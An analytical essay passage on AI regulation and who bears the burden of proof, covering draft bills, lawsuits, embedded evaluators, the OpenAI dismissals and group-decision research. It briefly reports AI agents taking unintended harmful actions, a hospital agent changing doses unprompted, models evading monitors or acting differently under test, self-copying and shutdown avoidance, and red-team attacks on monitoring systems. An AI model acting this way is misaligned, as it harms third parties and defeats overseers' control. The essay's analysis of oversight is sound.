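The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Liability works even if the regulator misses a danger, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers itself. It works badly for harms too large for any company to pay for. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start,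 and companies could release several more generations of models in that time.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would put the burden of proof on the government. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine a company and its models. The company could pay them as long as they remained independent. They would have 72 hours to report finding a risk that a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control could cause at least $1 billion in damage or at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to allow the model's suspension. TechSpot reports that no other federal agency could suspend it.

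The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would have to show that the catastrophic risk was imminent. A judge could stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons, which is a good argument for involving one. But the evidence about a new model will usually be uncertain, so such a high standard favours release.

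Suppose a dangerous model would do $1 billion in damage, and blocking a safe one would cost the public $100 million. Blocking a model is then better whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above about 9%. If the judge applied the ordinary civil standard, the government would have to show that the chance is above 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being dangerous would therefore go on sale, even though the expected loss would be $300 million from selling it and $70 million from blocking it.

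The word "imminent" could make the standard even stricter. If a company published a model for anyone to download, criminals might need a year to learn how to misuse it. The resulting catastrophe would not be imminent on the day of release, even though that would be the last day anyone could prevent it. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the draft, which would override some state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

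### A lawsuit built on the builders' warnings

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and public statements by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

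Those statements help the plaintiffs with the burden of producing evidence, because outsiders can quote the people building an unreleased model even though they can't easily test it. The companies can answer that calling a technology dangerous doesn't make it unfair to develop, and that the same leaders believe they can build it safely.

Private plaintiffs who sue under California's unfair competition law may fail before a court considers the merits. They must show that they lost money or property, and the risk of a future catastrophe isn't a loss of that kind. The recent challenges to the asbestos ban failed for a similar reason.

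If the case gets further, the legal test may be easier for critics to meet than it first appears. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. If the plaintiffs ask for an order before trial, judges usually consider both their chance of winning and the damage each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This resembles the comparison of false alarms with missed harms, although a judge would probably hesitate to stop an entire industry based on its executives' forecasts.

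### Who gets to see the evidence

Critics can meet a burden of proof only if they can get the evidence. Outsiders can criticise the two and a half hours it took to stop the agent in September only because OpenAI published the figure. If critics had the burden of persuasion but no access to the models, builders would in practice win most disputes.

Cotra uses "evidence transparency" to mean publishing the evidence itself as well as an evaluator's conclusion, and she gives three reasons for it. First, companies learn about each other's safety methods mostly from what they publish, because competitors find it hard to share details privately. Second, scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, can join the discussion. Third, readers can judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire one that is too friendly.

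Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases, because she finds the companies' claims too vague to check. She would rather have investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for many ways to test them. Auditing and this kind of research both seem necessary. An auditor could already check the claim that a stop takes 35 seconds, but whether a model would try to evade the monitor is still a research question.

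Publishing everything would be risky because details of a company's monitoring could help attackers, or a model that learned about them in training. Cotra accepts that companies will need to remove some confidential information. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR published an account of its methods but not its code or the instructions it gave its AI tools. Some evidence will probably remain private, so it matters who inside the company can see it.

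METR had tried such access at Anthropic by early 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators in September went further, because outsiders with roughly an employee's access can see what the company does day to day and choose what to investigate. OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors, and its procedures cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication.

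Evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for their access, and may hesitate to publish something that could lead the company to end that access. This pressure would be lower if they had a right to publish and someone outside the company settled disagreements about what must stay secret. A law such as the SAFE AI Act would reduce it further, because the company couldn't send government evaluators away.

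Businesses that use AI models need evidence too. Barrett and colleagues point out that a company building on somebody else's model would benefit from a safety case for that model, but that the leading developers don't supply them. The hospital whose agent changed doses without instruction, for example, could test its own prescription system but would know little about how the developer had tested the underlying model. Lee and colleagues add that a developer may make updates to its model that the customer can't control, and that these can invalidate a safety case the customer has already completed.

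### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are another source of evidence, and often the first to notice a problem. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

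The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know, and a company could enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who make trouble. Outsiders can't judge either account without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has most of those records, so it seems fair to expect more evidence from OpenAI, for example by letting an independent investigator read the messages and publish a conclusion.

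California law is similar in some cases. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious AI risks if they report certain dangers. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so a conversation with METR might not count, even when METR is working in the same building.

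## Do these norms lead to better research decisions?

Many arguments about these norms are predictions about how people behave. Habryka and Sabien expect constant criticism to drive builders away, while Davis expects mistakes to go uncorrected if critics have to earn the right to point them out. Psychologists and management researchers have tested similar predictions for decades, mostly on students and managers.

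A research group makes better decisions if it finds more of the real flaws in its plans, abandons fewer projects that would have worked, and moves effort to tests that could change its mind. These aims can conflict. A laboratory that cancelled every project anyone criticised would rarely pursue a flawed plan, but it would lose most of its good ideas. Experiments usually measure something simpler, such as how highly judges rate a group's recommendation or whether people changed their minds, which is an improvement only if their new beliefs are closer to the truth.

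### Who gets the burden in an ordinary argument?

In *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof*, Bailenson and Rips (1996) had people read disputes between two speakers and choose which one had more left to prove. Readers tended to choose whoever had made the first claim. They sometimes assigned a lighter burden to a speaker who ended with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?"

The opening claims might simply have been weaker, so Bailenson and Rips ran another experiment on nine topics, including abortion, in which they swapped which side spoke first but kept the claims the same. *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof* (1997) reports that 48 readers gave the first speaker the greater burden in 58% of the arguments, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Opening claims also got lower ratings within a dispute (2.67 out of 7 on average) than when other people read them in isolation (3.09).

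The effect is small, but it doesn't depend on who has the evidence or who would suffer from a mistake. If it applies to AI, whoever speaks first starts at a slight disadvantage, whether that is a critic publishing a warning or a company announcing its plan. Ending on a question like Amodei's about the extra time might also help the person who asks it, even if the question is unfair. The experiments don't show this directly, because their challenges asked for evidence, not a plan. The disputes in the 1997 experiment were also only six sentences long, and the readers had nothing to decide afterwards.

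### Problems first, solutions later

Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, thought that groups propose solutions too early. People become attached to their own suggestions and argue about those instead of the problem. He advised groups to discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone suggested a solution.

Robyn Dawes described one of Maier's role-playing exercises in a 1988 textbook. Three workers of unequal ability rotate among three jobs, and an efficiency expert calculates that productivity would rise by 20% if each stayed in the job that suited them best, but the most capable worker would find that boring. Groups that hadn't heard Maier's rule immediately argued about productivity and boredom. Groups that followed it were much more likely to notice that the two more capable workers could swap jobs while the third kept the easiest one, which would raise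 productivity by 19%.

In 1960, Maier and Richard Hoffman let groups solve a problem and then asked them for another solution, which tended to be better. But they asked the group responsible for the decision, after it had worked on the problem, and didn't require an outsider to supply an alternative before being heard. The forum commenter who grew up under socialism recommended a similar order, with complaints first and designs afterwards.

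Maier's exercise had a clear answer that the experimenters already knew. Research problems may have no such answer, and people sometimes understand a problem only after several solutions have failed. Christiano's builder and breaker method relies on this, because each failed proposal helps people understand the problem better. Maier's rule therefore seems better suited to a meeting about a newly reported flaw than to a whole research programme.

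Asking for a solution can also make people doubt the problem. Campbell and Kay tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one, Republicans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures and a possible remedy. According to Duke Today (2014), 55% accepted the forecast when the remedy relied on the free market, but only 22% did when it involved government regulation. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' belief in the forecast. Another study found a similar bias among liberals, who worried more about violent intruders after reading that gun control would reduce the danger than after reading that it would increase it (*Why free marketeers don't accept climate science*, Bangor Daily News, 2014).

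Requiring critics to propose a concrete alternative can bias how people judge their evidence. Suppose a critic finds that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. If she has to attach a remedy and proposes a six-month pause, a builder who opposes pauses has a motive to dismiss the finding. The finding might get a fairer hearing if she proposed better monitoring, even though the choice of remedy has no bearing on whether it is true. Having people judge the evidence of a flaw before they see any proposed remedy could help prevent this.

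The studies involved American voters and issues closely tied to party loyalty. Engineers reading test records may be less biased because the facts are easier to check. But a pause would threaten their income and years of their work, which is a stronger motive than most voters have for doubting a climate forecast.

### Criticism alone or a rival plan?

Management researchers have compared two ways of challenging a plan, and the difference between them resembles the disagreement between builders and critics. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks the plan and its assumptions, and the planners revise it. In dialectical inquiry, the challengers also develop a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate before the whole group decides.

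Richard Mason published an influential study of dialectical inquiry in 1969, and several field studies supported the method. In 1981 Cosier questioned whether the method needed a rival plan, since the benefits might come from examining assumptions, which a devil's advocate can do without proposing an alternative.

Experiments since then have mostly supported Cosier's suspicion. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave business students a company case to solve. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations than an ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but its final recommendations weren't clearly better.

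Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner then tested middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989). Both methods again produced better decisions than consensus, and the researchers found no difference between the two. But in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995), Valacich and Schwenk found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups that had to debate a rival plan. Perhaps a rival plan narrows the discussion to two options, whereas criticism alone prompts people to look for others.

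The results conflict on the quality of assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already warned that the order in which people saw the material might affect the results, and that some earlier experiments hadn't implemented the two methods properly.

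*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from half a century of this research. The experiments, which mostly used students, favoured devil's advocacy. The case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, and the field studies involved managers working on real strategies, often with senior leaders present. But a field study usually can't show what the same company would have decided without the method, so any success might be due to good managers or to the extra attention. These studies therefore don't establish that rival plans help experienced people with real decisions.

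On balance, this evidence counts against the claim that criticism is useless without an alternative. It doesn't show that alternatives are useless, and a group with enough time might well benefit from both. Every critic in the experiments also got a hearing, whereas a builder who demands an alternative may ignore critics who don't have one. The harm from that depends on how many valid criticisms the builder misses, as in the earlier example of 100 criticisms.

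In both of Schweiger's experiments, members of the groups that used criticism accepted their group's decision less readily than members of the consensus groups. In a laboratory, a slightly better plan may fail if half the team resents it. However, the managers in the 1989 study made better decisions, took less time and reacted more favourably as they gained experience with the methods.

### Sincere critics and assigned ones

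The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether it matters if a devil's advocate believes the criticism. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation somebody should receive and exchanged arguments with what seemed to be three other people, whose messages were actually preprogrammed. Two of them agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some groups, the third wanted a high amount, and participants learned either that this person sincerely held that view or that the experimenter had asked them to argue for it. The arguments were identical in both cases.

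Participants facing an assigned devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held. In a later study by Nemeth and colleagues, people produced more and better solutions when facing sincere dissent than when facing a devil's advocate, whether or not they knew what the advocate really believed. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes this to real disagreement stimulating people's own thinking, and says they can't properly argue with somebody who is pretending.

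An assigned critic can be worse than a sincere one and still better than none, so Varol (2018) goes too far in concluding from such research that appointing a devil's advocate doesn't work. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Nemeth's studies mainly measured how people think and how many good ideas they have, while Schwenk's meta-analysis was about judgments.

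A sincere critic can improve a group's decision even when the critic is wrong. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a choice among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever picked the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did much better, even when every member had started with a wrong candidate, because they discussed the information longer and more evenly. Groups did better still if one member favoured the right candidate from the start.

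This supports hearing critics even when their proposed alternatives are poor. If Karnofsky's tool AI was a bad design, arguing about it could still have exposed assumptions in the institute's own approach. But Schulz-Hardt's groups had all the necessary information between them. Nobody has all the information needed to predict how a superintelligent AI would behave, so a longer discussion might not help as much.

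Disagreement doesn't help every team. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict about their tasks performed worse on average, and a larger 2012 meta-analysis by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn found almost no overall relationship between task conflict and performance. These findings are mostly correlations in existing teams, where poor performance might cause arguments as well as result from them. They are still a reason not to assume that a laboratory with more disputes makes better decisions.

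An AI company can assign staff to attack a model, and it may also have employees who sincerely think it shouldn't release the model. Nemeth's results suggest that assigned attackers can't replace sincere objectors. Sincerity probably matters less when others can check the criticism quickly, as with a prompt that gets past a filter.

### Warnings and suggestions at work

Workplace researchers distinguish between suggesting improvements and warning of problems. In 2012 Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh twice surveyed 239 employees of a Chinese retailer. Employees who felt obliged to help the company were especially likely to make suggestions. Whether employees gave warnings depended most on how safe they felt speaking up.

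Suggestions and warnings may also have different benefits. In 2017 Alex Ning Li and colleagues studied 88 production teams. Productivity improved more in teams whose members made more suggestions, and safety improved more in teams whose members gave more warnings, apparently because those teams watched one another's work more closely. A company that told staff to bring solutions instead of problems might therefore get more good ideas but have more accidents. The finding is a correlation, so some other feature of the safer teams could explain it. It also may not apply to AI research, because errors on a production line are easier to see than most flaws in an AI model.

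In studies published in 2012, Ethan Burris found that managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who challenged existing practices than to those who supported them, and were less likely to adopt the challengers' ideas. An AI researcher who warns about a dangerous model may face a similar penalty without anyone breaking a rule, so a policy of inviting criticism may not produce much of it. The dismissals at OpenAI could discourage warnings further, whatever the reasons for them.

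### Weeks of argument about AI risk

Few projects have tested whether careful argument can bring builders and safety critics closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes one involving people who disagreed about the danger, though they weren't chosen as builders or critics. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

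| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

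Eight weeks of argument barely changed anyone's forecasts, and many of those who did change theirs said that the project's arguments weren't the reason. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. Both sides agreed that very capable AI was coming and could eventually do great harm, but they disagreed mainly about how fast that would happen, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

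The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to a top question to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so a test that would persuade one side often would not persuade the other.

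The project failed by the usual standard of persuasion, but it had some success in identifying informative tests. It showed that testing for dangerous abilities would interest both sides, and that many popular topics, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, would settle little. The project was small and had no comparison group. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried participants. Asking the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face attack would be a useful test of whether a real incident changes people's minds more than argument does.

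Readers of the results argued about the burden of proof. One suggested that worried participants relied on long theoretical arguments because they were predicting a break with history, which put the burden on them. Another thought this explanation was probably right but no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had not persuaded people with good forecasting records.

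Later results weaken the appeal to those records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed up 169 participants in its 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the next 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Neither result shows that the worried group was right about extinction.

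The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to use results due in 2030 to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on extinction. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's 25% with the estimates of an expert panel, which gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, though Amodei and the panel were estimating different events over different periods.

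Other scientists who have worked with their opponents report more changes of mind. In a survey for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned when each theory holds but kept their own. These scientists could usually run an experiment together, whereas the participants in the AI project had to wait years for most of their answers.

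The dispute may be hard to settle because it is more about cause and effect than about values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, breaks podcast arguments about AI into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims. It traces the disagreement over existential risk mostly to causal claims, in particular whether people can design a complex system to behave as they want or whether its behaviour emerges in ways they can't control. Experiments on existing models can at least inform that question.

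### When people do change their minds

Newcomers are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards.

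Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their confidence rose more than any other group's. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, too few to show a trend.

About an hour at a talk moved newcomers more than weeks of argument moved people who already had firm views. The newcomers' new estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, and a sceptical speaker might have moved the same people the other way. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and there was no comparison group. Soares also co-wrote the study, though he and Kestin state most of these limits themselves.

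*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on COVID-19 claims that the researchers knew to be true or false, so they could measure whether people's judgements became more accurate. It compared people who watched two AI systems debate a claim with people who got advice from one AI system arguing for one side. Debate moved people's confidence about 15 points towards the truth, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views. One-sided advice moved sceptics about 7 points towards the truth and people with mainstream views about 13 points away from it.

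This is good evidence for hearing both sides, including a critic who only challenges the other side's claims. But judges of COVID-19 claims could rely on facts that scientists had already established. Judges of a dispute over what a future AI would do may not have such facts, so the more persuasive debater might win without being right.

### From students to AI laboratories

The finding most likely to apply to AI research is that criticism helps groups that would otherwise agree too easily. This effect appears in experiments with students and managers, and it doesn't depend on the critic having a better plan. AI researchers are just as capable of agreeing too easily, especially when they share an employer, a deadline and a belief in their approach.

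It is much less clear which method would work best in an AI laboratory, or by how much. Students in an experiment usually spend a few hours on a case and lose nothing if they are wrong. AI researchers know far more and may spend months on a project, and their companies can lose money by waiting. Experts may find flaws that students would miss, but they may also be better at defending a bad plan. A rival plan that takes students an hour to write could take an AI team weeks of work and a lot of computing power, so requiring one could be a greater burden than the experiments suggest.

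In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, did not. The experiment tested access rather than the burden of proof, and it had only four teams. Still, it suggests that requiring builders to share evidence could help more in finding flaws than requiring critics to offer alternatives.

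A company could test the demand for alternatives with an experiment. It could give reviewers a mix of sound research plans and plans with a planted flaw, and tell a random half of the reviewers that every criticism must come with an alternative. It would then compare how many flaws each group found and how many sound plans each group rejected. It could also ask each reviewer to choose one follow-up test, and count how many of those tests would reveal the planted flaw.

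Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If reviewers find the flaw with probability *p*₁ under one rule and *p*₂ under the other, the number of flawed plans needed under each rule, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If requiring an alternative reduced the share of flaws found from 50% to 40%, the company would need about 385 reviews of flawed plans under each rule to detect the drop. If the share fell to 30%, about 90 would be enough. With 12 under each rule, the company could reliably detect only a drop about as large as one from 75% to 25%, or larger.

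A large AI company probably reviews enough plans to run this trial within a year. The planted flaws would have to be ones somebody already understands, so the trial would reveal more about ordinary mistakes, such as a faulty test or a missing safeguard, than about dangers no one has yet recognised. Several companies could pool their results, which would also show whether the answer depends on who runs the laboratory.
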